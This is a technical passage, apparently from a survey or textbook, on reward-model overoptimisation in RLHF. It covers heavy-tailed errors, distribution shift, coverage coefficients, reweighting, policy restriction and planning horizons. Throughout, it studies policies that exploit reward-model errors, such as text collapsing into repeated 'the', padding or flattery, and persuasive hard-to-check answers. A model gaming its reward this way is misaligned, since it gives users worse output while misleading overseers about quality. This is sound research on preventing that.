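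Armstrong is right that a known reason for caution should in principle go into the beliefs. But developers often know only that a reward model is unreliable on unusual responses, without knowing which responses it overrates or by how much, and the standard training procedure has no way to include knowledge that vague. A limit on optimisation is a crude way to use it. The limit will sometimes rule out an excellent response, and how often depends on how fast the errors grow among the highest scores.

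### Light and heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) formalise this question in *Catastrophic Goodhart* by writing the learned reward as the true reward plus an error and considering how both vary across the reference policy's responses. The error has a heavy tail if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, and a light tail otherwise. Formally, the tail is heavy if P(error > x) · e^(tx) goes to infinity for every t > 0.

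The normal distribution has a light tail. Fewer than 1% of its values above 4 standard deviations are also above 5, as Thomas and Kwa (2023) point out in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*. A Pareto distribution with P(error > x) = 1/x² has a heavy tail, and 64% of its values above 4 are also above 5. If quality and error both have light tails, a response with an extremely high learned reward usually combines a fair amount of each, because an extreme amount of either is so rare. If only the error has a heavy tail, nearly all of an extremely high learned reward is likely to be error.

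With light tails and independent errors, optimisation keeps working. As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's probability by e^(learned reward/β), up to a constant. Since the learned reward is a sum, this factor splits in two:

e^((true reward + error)/β) = e^(true reward/β) · e^(error/β)

If the error is independent of the true reward, the second factor does not change the distribution of true reward, so the policy gets as much true reward as it would from a perfect reward model with the same β. Suppose true reward and error are both normal with variance 1, and β is 0.5. Average true reward and average error each rise by 2, and the policy moves 4 nats from the reference policy. With a perfect reward model, the same gain in true reward would take only 2 nats. The error therefore adds 2 nats of distance and makes the learned reward overstate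 the true reward by 2 on average, but average true reward never falls.

Kwa and colleagues prove that, if true reward has no upper bound, it grows without limit as β approaches zero. Under these assumptions, limiting the optimisation only reduces true reward.

### Enormous reward at almost no distance

Heavy tails reverse the result. Suppose the learned reward of the reference policy's responses follows the Pareto distribution above, starting at 1, with an average of 2. One response in 100 million scores above 10,000. A new policy produces these responses once in every 1,000 and keeps the relative probabilities of all the others. Its divergence from the reference policy is

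0.001 · ln(0.001 / 0.00000001) + 0.999 · ln 0.999 ≈ 0.0115 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.01 nats

Responses that score above 10,000 have an average score of 20,000, so the change raises the average learned reward by about 0.001 × 20,000, or 20. If the learned reward were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the same 0.01 nats would raise its average by at most 0.15, and a rise of 20 would require 200 nats.

The KL divergence can be even smaller. Responses that score above a million have a probability of one in a trillion, and raising this to one in 100,000 again lifts the average reward by 20, with a divergence of about 0.00015 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, policies can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small divergence, so no value of β in the KL penalty rules such policies out.

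Meanwhile the true reward hardly changes. At least 99.9% of the new policy's responses are the kind the reference policy would write, and the rest score highly because of errors in the learned reward. Kwa and colleagues show that if true reward has a light tail, its average can rise no higher than the reference policy's as the divergence approaches zero. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. The policy gains nothing from optimisation, though the theorem does not show that it becomes much worse than the reference policy.

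Other measures share KL divergence's weakness. Kwa and colleagues also considered choosing at random among responses whose learned reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings average true reward back to its starting level. If the error's tail is light enough and true reward is unbounded, average true reward rises indefinitely.

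Errors can have a heavy tail simply because some options are noisier than others. In one example from *AISC team report*, each option's error is normal, but the errors together have a heavy tail because their standard deviations follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.3. As the score increases, the expected true reward first rises and then falls back to the prior mean, because an extremely high score almost certainly belongs to one of the noisiest options. An agent that knew this would choose an option with a moderately high score.

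Kwa and colleagues saw the same pattern when they simulated best-of-n with up to 65,536 draws. Where the error had a finite standard deviation, they made the standard deviation of true reward twice as large, so most of the variation in scores came from true reward. With normal errors, the true reward of the selected draw kept rising as the number of draws grew. With moderately heavy-tailed errors, it rose and then fell, and in five of six cases the decline began at roughly 100 to 1,000 draws. With the heaviest tail they tried, selection never produced a significant gain.

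They also produced the failure in a language model. They treated one reward model's score as the true reward and added a heavy-tailed bonus for using the word "the"; the sum served as the learned reward. They then used PPO to train a 1-billion-parameter model on this sum, with a KL penalty adjusted automatically to keep the divergence near a target. Midway through training, the text was still reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later it was mostly strings of "the", with learned rewards above a billion.

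The bonus was artificial, and Kwa and colleagues note that capping the reward would have prevented the result. Any upper bound on the learned reward removes the heavy tail, but it also hides real differences above the bound. This matters where the true reward itself has a heavy tail. For example, an agent that trades shares would have no incentive to account for the largest gains and losses.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

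Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a Pythia-based model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 2 7B-chat, which is closer to how reward models are used in practice. The smaller model's scores on random tokens were approximately normal, as were Starling's on the Llama-written text. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

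Sampling rarely finds the most extreme responses, so the team also ran an automated search for strings that Starling would score highly. The highest-scoring string it found scored only 2.2, and Llama was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A policy that produced this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from Llama and would gain less than 0.03 in average reward. At the same divergence, a policy could return only responses that score in the top 1 in 600,000 of Llama's own, which would raise average reward far more.

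These results are consistent with light tails. They are strong evidence against a tail like the Pareto example, since 16,000 draws from that distribution would usually include a score above 100. They are weaker evidence against a rare flaw that affects one response in 100 million, because a sample of this size would almost certainly miss it and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings. The team also measured the learned reward rather than its error, although a heavy-tailed error would normally show up in the learned reward. Tests on two models of modest size can't establish whether reward models in general have light-tailed errors, and Kwa and colleagues warn that future ones may have heavy-tailed errors.

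Light-tailed errors alone would not explain the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured. OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones, but Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the errors were not independent of quality. Their guarantee fails without independence, even if the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward.

In their example, true reward is normal with variance 1, the learned reward is exact for responses with true rewards below −1 or above 1, and those in between have normal errors with variance 4. Truly excellent responses are then much rarer than mediocre ones with large errors. At very high thresholds, nearly every selected response is mediocre, with a true reward of at most 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the average as 0. It should be 1, because selection still favours the best of the mediocre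 responses.)

Errors can also be tied directly to low quality, because a feature that earns undeserved reward, such as padding or flattery, may itself make a response worse. A policy selected for such errors loses true reward as its score rises, even if the errors have a light tail. Kwa and colleagues suggest looking for reward models whose errors are unrelated to what people value, so that a policy could collect undeserved reward without producing worse responses.

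## How distribution shift makes an accurate reward model unreliable

Gao and colleagues suspected that unfamiliar responses caused much of the fall in true reward they measured. The general problem is distribution shift, which occurs when a reward model is used on situations or responses that differ from those it was trained on. The model can then be unreliable even if it did well on every test drawn from its original data.

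The policy's responses change during training, because training is meant to make some responses more common than they were under the reference policy. Prompts or the surrounding environment can change after release, as when a summariser trained on Reddit posts starts to receive legal contracts. What people want can also change, for example if readers who used to like thorough summaries come to prefer short ones. New responses and prompts don't change the true reward, but the reward model has to score text unlike its training data. A change in what people want makes the old scores wrong even for familiar text.

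### The coverage coefficient

A reward model's errors matter more when the policy makes the wrongly scored responses more common. The coverage coefficient C limits how much worse this can get. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, define it as the average, under the new policy, of its probability ratio to the reference policy:

C(π) = Σ π(y | x) · π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)

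with a further average over prompts. The reference policy itself has C = 1. If a prompt has 100 equally likely answers, a policy that chooses evenly among half of them has C = 2, and a policy that always gives the same answer has C = 100. The coefficient is closely related to the chi-squared divergence, a distance based on squared probability ratios. In the notation of Huang, Zhan and colleagues, C equals 1 plus twice that divergence.

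To see how C limits the error, let e be the size of the reward model's error on a response, once the learned and true rewards share the same zero point. The average error under the new policy is

Σ π · e = Σ π₀ · (π/π₀) · e

which is the reference policy's average of a product, the probability ratio times the error. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the two average squares multiplied together. The average square of the ratio is Σ π₀ · (π/π₀)², which simplifies to Σ π · (π/π₀), or C. Therefore

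average error under π ≤ √(C × mean squared error under π₀)

Suppose a reward model is exactly right on 99% of the reference policy's responses and overrates the other 1% by 1. Its average error and its mean squared error are both 0.01. A policy that writes only the overrated responses makes each of them 100 times as common, so C = 100 and the limit is √(100 × 0.01) = 1. The policy's average error equals this limit and is 100 times the original figure. Optimisation can produce this policy. If the overrated responses are really 0.5 worse than the rest, the reward model scores them 0.5 higher, and a policy that maximises the learned reward will write only those responses.

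The error reaches the limit only when the probability ratios line up with the errors in this way. If the policy's changes are unrelated to the errors, C can be large while the average error stays the same. C therefore describes the worst case for a given amount of change in the policy. Optimisation pushes the policy towards that case because it raises the probability of whatever the reward model scores highly, whether or not the score is deserved.

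This kind of movement can barely change the KL divergence. The earlier policy, which raised the probability of some responses from one in 100 million to one in 1,000, is only about 0.01 nats from the reference policy, but its coverage coefficient is about 101.

The optimiser can rank a policy above the best one only if the learned reward underrates the best policy, overrates the chosen one, or both. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that, for objectives with a KL penalty, regret is at most the sum of these two errors. C is fixed for the best policy, but its value for the chosen policy depends on which policy the optimiser reaches. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) explains that guarantees about how much data is enough likewise depend on whether the data must cover one good policy or every policy the optimiser might choose.

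C can also exaggerate the danger, because it treats the errors on different responses as unrelated, whereas real reward models generalise. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) considers rewards that are weighted sums of d features, such as length or the number of facts covered. The data then only have to vary enough along each feature to estimate its weight, and need not include anything like the new response. With a well-chosen reference policy, the squared error on any response is at most roughly d times the average squared error. Ten features would therefore multiply the typical error by about 3 at worst, however far the policy moved. This guarantee fails if people care about something the features don't capture, or if the compared responses hardly varied along one of the features.

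### What a good test result leaves open

The flawed reward model above would pass an ordinary test. In about 98% of pairs sampled from the reference policy, both responses are among the 99% that the model scores correctly, so it ranks at least 98% of such pairs correctly. Human labels are much noisier than this, so the test results would not show the flaw.

Held-out accuracy measures error at C = 1, so for any other policy a developer also has to account for that policy's coverage. With a mean squared error of 0.01, the inequality guarantees an average error of at most 0.3 only if C is no more than 0.3²/0.01, or 9. If nothing limits the optimisation, C can grow as large as one divided by the probability of the rarest response, which is too large for any realistic test accuracy to offset. A larger test set helps only up to a point, because it can still miss a flaw that occurs in one response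 in 100,000, and a policy that exploits only that flaw has C = 100,000.

Testing the reward model on the new policy's responses may not reveal the problem either. In the example, the reward model overrates all of them by the same amount, so it ranks them correctly against one another. The error appears only when someone compares them with responses from the reference policy. To find out whether training has helped, developers should therefore have people judge responses from both policies side by side.

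The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends watching for signs of distribution shift both during training and after release. These signs include changes in the distribution of scores, disagreement between checkers, and responses that receive unusually high rewards but do poorly on an independent check. The survey also recommends evaluating the policy with tests other than the reward model used to train it.

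### Accuracy on unfamiliar text

Measured accuracy can fall sharply under distribution shift. In mathematics experiments from *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), two kinds of reward model built from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ranked 97% to 98% of familiar pairs correctly. In a different domain, their accuracy was 56% and 52%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Under a smaller shift, in the tokens used, the explicit reward model still ranked 92% of pairs correctly, while the implicit one, which expresses reward through a policy's own probabilities as DPO does, fell to 52%. The paper finds that implicit reward models are generally less robust to such changes in wording, but do about as well as explicit ones, or better, under a change of domain.

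A reward model loses less accuracy when the new task resembles the old one. *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested models on HH-RLHF, a collection of human judgements about helpful and harmless answers. Eurus-RM-7b, a general-purpose reward model, agreed with 65.0% of the judgements, while a model trained on that collection agreed with 74.6%. The two models differ in more than their training data, so the gap does not measure the effect of shift alone. Part of the gap may also exist because labelers wanted different things, and better judgement of unfamiliar text would not close that part.

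*Reward Auditor* (2025) tested well-known reward models under ten kinds of perturbation meant to resemble real use. On chat data, all ten had statistically significant effects on two recent Skywork models, and six did on an older 27-billion-parameter Skywork model. A statistically significant effect can be small, so these counts do not show which models lose more accuracy.

### Collecting fresh comparisons

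A developer can update the reward model as the policy changes instead of limiting the policy, most directly by repeatedly collecting feedback on the policy's latest responses. The coverage coefficient then uses the probabilities of the policy that generated those responses instead of those of the original reference policy, and it starts again at 1.

*Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) gives a condition under which the trained policy's responses should also be informative about the best policy. Suppose a developer trains a policy with a KL penalty of strength β, and the learned reward is never wrong by more than δ. The paper's result implies that the policy the true reward would have produced has a coverage coefficient of at most e^(2δ/β) relative to the trained one. If δ and β are both 0.5, this bound is about 7.4, so comparisons of the trained policy's responses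 are quite informative about the better policy. If β falls to 0.1, the bound rises to about 22,000 and guarantees almost nothing. Limiting how far the policy moves in one round therefore makes the comparisons collected from it more useful for the next.

In one version of the four-round experiments by Wolf and colleagues, each reward model learned only from the latest round's comparisons, so later models had no more data than the first. Policies in the fourth round still did much better than those in the first, so the source of the comparisons mattered as well as their number. Keeping the old comparisons too worked best, probably because a policy restarted from the reference policy produces familiar responses before unfamiliar ones, and the reward model has to score both accurately.

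Wolf and colleagues looked for ways to carry information from round to round that used fewer resources. Averaging the scores of all the reward models so far, or averaging their parameters, did no better overall than using the latest model alone. Combining models was more useful when they had 160 million parameters instead of 70 million. By the fourth round at the larger size, taking either the average or the lowest of the models' scores came close to the results from keeping all the data.

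Repeatedly collecting new comparisons did not remove the shift within a round. Average learned and gold scores came closer together over the rounds, but in every round the two score distributions diverged again once the policy had moved far enough. New comparisons reflect the policy at the time people made them, and the policy starts to change as soon as training resumes.

This approach also costs more than the others. Every round needs new judgements, and if the developer keeps the old ones, the compute needed to train the reward model grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The approach assumes that labelers can judge the new responses as accurately as the old ones. These experiments used labels from a gold model, so they do not test what happens when a policy learns to write responses that people find persuasive or hard to check.

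### Reweighting the old comparisons

Importance weighting reuses the existing labels. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama note in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that a reward model usually cannot match human preferences everywhere. Ordinary training finds the best fit for the responses the reference policy usually gives, which can make the fit worse for rarer ones. Even with unlimited comparisons of the same kind, the resulting model may be a poor fit for the new policy's responses.

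Their remedy is to retrain the reward model with a weight on each comparison:

weight = [π(A)/π₀(A)] × [π(B)/π₀(B)]

If the current policy is four times as likely as the reference policy to write response A and half as likely to write response B, the comparison between them gets a weight of 4 × 0.5 = 2. In the language-model experiments, the team recalculated these weights and retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training samples. At each new stage, they also measured KL divergence from the policy at the start of that stage, since the retrained reward model should be most accurate near that policy.

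In a two-dimensional problem with a tiny neural network as the reward model, three rounds of retraining with the correction led to a nearly optimal policy, while standard PPO stalled. A network that small cannot fit the whole reward function, so choosing where it should fit well makes a large difference. The correction matters less for a large reward model.

Text is harder because the weights become enormous. If each of 50 tokens is 1.5 times as likely under the new policy, the whole response is over 600 million times as likely. The error bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove grows in proportion to the largest weight, and offsetting a largest weight of just 10 would take roughly 100 times as many comparisons. They raised the weights to the power 0.001 to keep them manageable. A pair of responses that has become a million times as likely then counts only 1.4% more than a pair whose probability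 hasn't changed, so the reweighted data are almost the same as the original.

The method nevertheless produced better policies. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with it wrote summaries that the gold model preferred to the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for PPO, averaged over three runs. On a chatbot task, the gains were about 3 percentage points. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeler and judge, the method raised the win rate on summaries from 57.0% to 70.4%. Training took 19% longer (653 minutes instead of 549) and needed no new labels.

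A further experiment, with one run per method, suggests that most of the improvement did not come from the weights.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with its value estimates reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the KL reference moved | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model accounts for about two-thirds of the total gain. The retrained reward model and everything else account for the remaining 4 points or so, and the main results varied by 2 to 3 points between runs, so the evidence that reweighting itself helps with language models is weak. However, a penalty tied permanently to the original policy was blocking improvements that the original reward model could already guide, and Ackermann and colleagues could not get the same results from PPO just by weakening the penalty.

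Importance weighting also has requirements that fresh comparisons avoid. The developer must know how likely the original policy was to write each compared response, which may be impossible for data from mixed sources. It assumes that people's preferences between any two responses stay the same. And it cannot help if nobody compared responses like the new policy's, because the data then contains no relevant comparisons to weight more heavily.

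### Reward models that follow the policy

In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) update the reward model at every training step, again without new labels. Their method, R2M, gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers from which the policy computes its next token. They found that two responses tend to have more similar hidden states when people labelled both as preferred or both as rejected than when the labels differ, and that this gap widens in the deeper layers.

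R2M adds a small module that combines the policy's hidden states with the reward model's own representation of the response. The hidden states have little influence at first and more as training goes on. After each policy update, R2M takes several responses to the same prompt, treats the highest-scoring one as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, and trains the reward model on that pair. Late in training, the responses become alike and get nearly identical scores, so a second term in the loss spreads the scores further apart. R2M updates only the new module and the final scoring layer, so it needs little extra time and memory.

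The original reward model was right 72.3% of the time on a test set from UltraFeedback, a large collection of comparisons. Adding the untrained module lowered accuracy to about 69%, but training alongside the policy raised it to 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with another. R2M also raised the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, from 30.2% to 38.2%, and from 28.4% to 34.5% after a correction for length. On the Reddit summaries, a smaller model improved from 75.3% to 81.6%.

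The hidden states seem to help. Replacing them with random noise lowered the Llama model's win rate to 26.4%, below the result without R2M. Updating only the scoring layer, with no hidden states, gave a win rate of just 31.8%.

It is less clear that R2M corrects the errors that matter most under distribution shift. It uses the reward model's own scores to choose the preferred response, so if a padded summary gets the top score, the update increases the reward for padding, and no outside judgement corrects this. The accuracy figures come from a fixed set of comparisons, so they do not show how well the reward model ranks the optimised policy's own responses. The benchmark results are better evidence because they measure the policies separately from the reward model, and the R2M policies did better even though they had moved further from the reference policy. R2M's success may depend partly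 on starting with a reward model whose highest and lowest scores are already mostly in the right order. R2M also makes the score depend on the policy's internal states, so in principle changes in those states could raise the score without any change in the text.

### Which shifts a limit can help with

A limit tied to the reference policy works best when the shift comes from changes in the policy's own responses. On the training prompts, limiting C to 4 keeps the average error to at most twice the root mean squared error under the reference policy, and requires no new labels. However, the policy must also forgo excellent responses that the reference policy rarely produces, even if the reward model scores them correctly.

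How well a limit on optimisation protects against errors on new prompts depends on whether it applies during training or at the time of use. A KL penalty applies during training and controls the average divergence from the reference policy on the training prompts. A summariser can therefore stay close to the reference policy on Reddit posts and still behave very differently from it on legal contracts. Best-of-n sampling applies its limit at the time of use, so with n = 16, no response can become more than 16 times as likely as it was under the original policy, whatever the prompt.

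Even then, the right amount of optimisation may be smaller on unfamiliar prompts. If the reward model's mean squared error is 0.01 on Reddit posts and 0.25 on contracts, the same value of C permits an average error five times as large on the contracts. A limit also cannot make the reference policy better at summarising contracts, and staying close to a policy that does the task badly does not by itself ensure safety. Prompts from an attacker are harder still to handle, because the attacker chooses them to make the reward model's error large.

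Limiting a policy's distance from the reference policy does not help when people's preferences change. If readers now want short summaries, a reward model trained on their old preferences is wrong even about the reference policy's own output, where C is 1. A tight limit can make the problem worse by keeping the policy close to behaviour that people no longer like. Reweighting old comparisons or training on the reward model's own rankings would repeat the outdated preferences, so the developer needs new judgements and may also have to discard some old ones. Wolf and colleagues got their best results by keeping every comparison, but their gold model's preferences never changed.

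## Restricting the set of policies that may be chosen

A simple way to limit optimisation is to give the optimiser fewer policies to choose from. If none of them produces the responses that the learned reward overrates, the reward's errors do little harm. But the restriction may also remove the best policy, so it helps only if the errors it prevents would have reduced quality by more than the restriction does.

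Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out this trade-off for a closely related problem. In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns to predict what each action will lead to, then uses those predictions to plan. Some plans look excellent only because the predictions are wrong, and a thorough search tends to find them, a problem the paper calls planner overfitting. It resembles overoptimisation, except that the agent misjudges the results of its actions rather than how good those results are.

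### What a smaller class costs and saves

Let J(π) be a policy's average true reward, as before, and Ĵ(π) its average learned reward. Three policies matter:

- π* has the highest true reward of all the available policies.
- ρ has the highest true reward in the restricted class.
- ρ̂ has the highest learned reward in the restricted class, so the optimiser chooses it.

Adding and subtracting the same quantities splits the regret of ρ̂ into four parts:

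J(π*) − J(ρ̂) = [J(π*) − J(ρ)] + [J(ρ) − Ĵ(ρ)] + [Ĵ(ρ) − Ĵ(ρ̂)] + [Ĵ(ρ̂) − J(ρ̂)]

The part Ĵ(ρ) − Ĵ(ρ̂) is never positive, because no policy in the class has a higher learned reward than ρ̂. The parts J(ρ) − Ĵ(ρ) and Ĵ(ρ̂) − J(ρ̂) are errors in evaluating two policies in the class, so neither can exceed the largest such error. Therefore

regret ≤ [J(π*) − J(ρ)] + 2 × (largest |J − Ĵ| in the class)

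The bracketed expression is the sacrifice, which is the true reward lost by leaving better policies out of the class. The rest is the error term. Adding policies to a class never increases the sacrifice and never reduces the error term.

Arumugam and colleagues proved this for an agent that knows the reward and has learned an imperfect model of its environment. The proof uses only two scores for each policy, so it also holds when Ĵ comes from a learned reward. Adding a constant to every learned reward does not change which policy is chosen, and the constant cancels because the two errors enter with opposite signs. One can therefore choose the constant that minimises the largest error.

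The earlier example of three summaries illustrates the decomposition. Their true rewards were 1.0, 1.4 and 0.2, and their learned rewards were 1.1, 1.3 and 1.9. Suppose each policy always writes one of the three.

| Summaries allowed | Choice | Sacrifice | Error term | Limit on regret | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Third | 0 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| First and second | Second | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
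| First and third | Third | 0.4 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| First only | First | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Removing the third summary, which is overrated, eliminates the regret. Removing the second instead leaves the regret at 1.2, although the class is just as small. A restriction therefore works by removing the policies that exploit errors, and making the class smaller does not guarantee this.

### How much data a larger class needs

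The size of the class matters more directly when a designer tests each policy separately. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the designer scores each of N policies on n independent trials. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that one policy's average score misses its true average by more than t is at most 2e^(−2nt²). The chance that this happens to any of the N policies is at most N times as large. Setting this to 5% and solving for t gives

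error term = 2t = 2 · √( ln(40N) / (2n) )

With 100 trials per policy, the error term is 0.35 for 10 policies and 0.59 for a million. The larger class has the better guarantee only if its best policy is about 0.25 better than the best of the 10. With 10,000 trials per policy, the error terms fall to 0.035 and 0.059, and an advantage of 0.025 is enough, so more data justifies a larger class. These are worst-case guarantees, and the actual regret will usually be smaller.

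Scoring more responses with the same reward model measures Ĵ more precisely but leaves the model's errors unchanged, so it does not give the designer independent trials of the true reward. Bounding the coverage coefficient is another way to limit the error term. If every policy in the class has a coverage coefficient of at most 4, and the reward model's mean squared error under the reference policy is 0.01, then no policy's average error exceeds √(4 × 0.01), or 0.2. The error term is then at most twice that, or 0.4, however many policies the class contains. A distance penalty is a softer version of this restriction.

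### Shorter planning horizons

An agent that acts over many steps can restrict its plans by giving less weight to distant rewards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor γ, which is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its value, but with γ = 0.9 it keeps less than 0.003%. The planning horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 10 steps for γ = 0.9.

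Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, showed that lowering the discount factor γ restricts the class of policies. They assumed that the agent knows the reward for each action in each state but must estimate the probabilities of moving from one state to another. They counted the policies that could be optimal under some set of these transition probabilities. At γ = 0 there is only one (barring ties), because the agent always takes the largest immediate reward wherever it leads. Raising γ adds policies to this class and removes none. For γ close enough to 1, at least 256 of the 1,024 policies in a problem with 10 states and 2 actions are potentially optimal, unless every state offers the same maximum reward.

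Lengthening the horizon removes no policy from the class, because slowing the world down can compensate for the longer horizon. A policy that is optimal at γ = 0.9 is also optimal at γ = 0.99 in a world where each action does nothing 91% of the time and otherwise has its original effect.

Now suppose the agent plans with γ, but its performance counts rewards with a higher discount factor, γ*. Let the largest reward be R, the number of states S and the number of actions A. The agent has n observations of each action in each state, and Π is the number of potentially optimal policies. Jiang and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

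R(γ* − γ) / ((1 − γ*)(1 − γ)) + (2R / (1 − γ)²) · √( ln(2·S·A·Π/δ) / (2n) )

The part before the plus sign is the sacrifice, the loss from planning short-sightedly even with perfect knowledge. It is zero when γ = γ*. The rest is the error term, which grows with γ because the policy class grows and because errors add up over a longer future. More data reduces only the error term, so the best horizon lengthens as data accumulates.

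The bound explains the pattern but is too loose for choosing a horizon. With R = 1 and γ* = 0.99, no policy can lose more than 100. But with 10 states, 2 actions, 20 observations of each action in each state and 95% confidence, the bound at γ = 0.9 is about 207 when the class contains all 1,024 policies.

Jiang and colleagues then tested the prediction on 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions. The agent estimated each problem from 5, 10, 20 or 50 short runs of random actions, planned with values of γ from 0 to 0.99, and acted in the real problem, where γ* was 0.99. The loss was typically lowest at an intermediate γ. The best γ averaged well below 0.99 at every dataset size, and in almost every problem it tended to rise with more data. Arumugam and colleagues replicated the pattern. They also found that the class of potentially optimal policies grew gradually with γ. Intermediate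 settings would have been much less useful if the class had jumped in size at one value.

A similar trade-off appeared when the model was accurate but the agent had limited time to search it. In RockSample, a standard planning benchmark, the best planning depth increased as the number of simulated futures rose from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000.

To choose γ, Jiang and colleagues split the observations into three parts, planned with two, and evaluated the plan in a model built from the third. They rotated the parts and picked the γ that performed best, which gave losses close to those of the best fixed γ at every dataset size. These observations came from random actions and covered the whole problem. The comparisons used to train a reward model mostly cover responses the reference policy already gives, so the same procedure would be less likely to reveal errors on other responses.

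### Short horizons when the reward is learned

The counting argument fails if the reward is also uncertain. Any policy can then be optimal at γ = 0, because some reward function favours the policy's action in every state. Jiang and colleagues therefore proved a second bound using Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of functions can fit random noise. They did not prove that this complexity falls as the horizon shortens, but it did in 10,000 random problems with estimated rewards.

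A short horizon also limits how much errors in the reward add up. If the learned reward is wrong by up to 0.1 at each step, the discounted total can be wrong by up to 10 at γ = 0.99 but only by up to 0.2 at γ = 0.5.

*MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains an agent only on the reward for its next action to prevent exploits that take several steps. The agent gains nothing from a step that merely prepares for a later exploit. To keep the agent from acting short-sightedly, the reward reflects an overseer's judgement of the action's longer-term consequences. The agent misses good plans whose value the overseer cannot recognise in advance, and it can still exploit an error in the reward for a single action. The method is less useful for standard RLHF, which usually treats a whole response as one action.

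A short horizon also greatly hurts performance when success depends on the distant future. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) argues that lowering the discount factor is infeasible for long tasks with sparse rewards, such as reaching a faraway goal. An agent with γ = 0.9 has almost no reason to pursue a reward 100 steps away.

### Random actions and smaller networks

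Arumugam and colleagues tried two other restrictions. In one, the agent plans as if it will take a random action with probability ε at each step, which makes it harder to tailor a plan to the model's errors. In the random problems, intermediate values of ε gave the lowest loss, and the best ε fell as the amount of data grew. The curves were nearly mirror images of those for γ. Arumugam and colleagues suggest that random actions may shorten the effective horizon by making distant states harder to predict, which reduces those states' influence on the plan.

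*Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Rathnam, Murphy and Doshi-Velez, 2021) shows that both restrictions amount to planning with altered transitions. Lowering γ is equivalent to adding a chance at each step that the episode ends. Adding random actions is equivalent to blending the predicted effect of each action with the average effect of all the actions.

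Their analysis also shows a weakness of short horizons. Lowering γ has the same effect on the plan as adding imaginary observations in proportion to the real ones and spreading them evenly over all possible next states. Lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.6 adds 50 imaginary observations for an action with 100 real ones, and only 2 for an action with 4. This changes both estimates by the same proportion, whereas a restriction designed for limited data should correct the rarely observed action more.

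In tests on three small problems, no method was always best. When the data came from random actions, planning for random actions worked best in the problem where the agent could fall off a cliff, as Rathnam and colleagues had predicted. The ranking reversed when some of the data came from a good policy. In a problem with a small reward nearby and a larger one further away, none of the restrictions helped once enough of the data came from the optimal policy.

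Arumugam and colleagues also tried a second restriction, a smaller policy network. They used Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must land gently in a target area. They collected 40,000 episodes, trained a network to predict the craft's motion, and then trained policies inside this learned simulator. The policy networks had one hidden layer with between 1 and 2,000 units, and the team averaged the results over 40 runs. Performance in the learned simulator kept improving as the hidden layer grew, but performance in the real environment fell once the layer had more than about 250 units.

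This result closely resembles overoptimisation, and it occurred with plenty of data. The learned simulator had only two hidden layers of 32 units, so many of its errors may have come from its small size. The decomposition covers such errors, but the bounds that shrink as n grows do not, because more episodes won't correct a model that is too simple to fit them. The experiment also used only one task, so it doesn't show whether 250 units is the right size for others.

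### Newer evidence on planning horizons

Errors in a learned simulator compound because each prediction becomes the input to the next. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) warns that a planner can exploit these errors and assign high value to plans that would never work in reality. According to *HaM-World* (2026), distinct predicted states can also gradually merge over a long simulation, so the planner can no longer tell its candidate plans apart.

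A short horizon can also work better when an agent has poor information about the current state. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart with five discount factors between 0 and 0.98. With perfect sensors, agents with the longest horizon earned the most reward. With moderate sensor noise, agents with shorter horizons could do better, and with heavy noise the agents learned nothing at any horizon. A horizon chosen with accurate sensors may therefore be too long if the sensors become less reliable after release.

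A planner that fails over long distances may, however, need a better objective rather than a shorter horizon. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) describes a planner that reached 94% of nearby goals but only 26% of goals four times as far away. When the planner instead optimised a learned estimate of how reachable the goal was, it reached 98% of goals at both distances. Restricting the horizon would have given up the distant goals and left the faulty objective in place.

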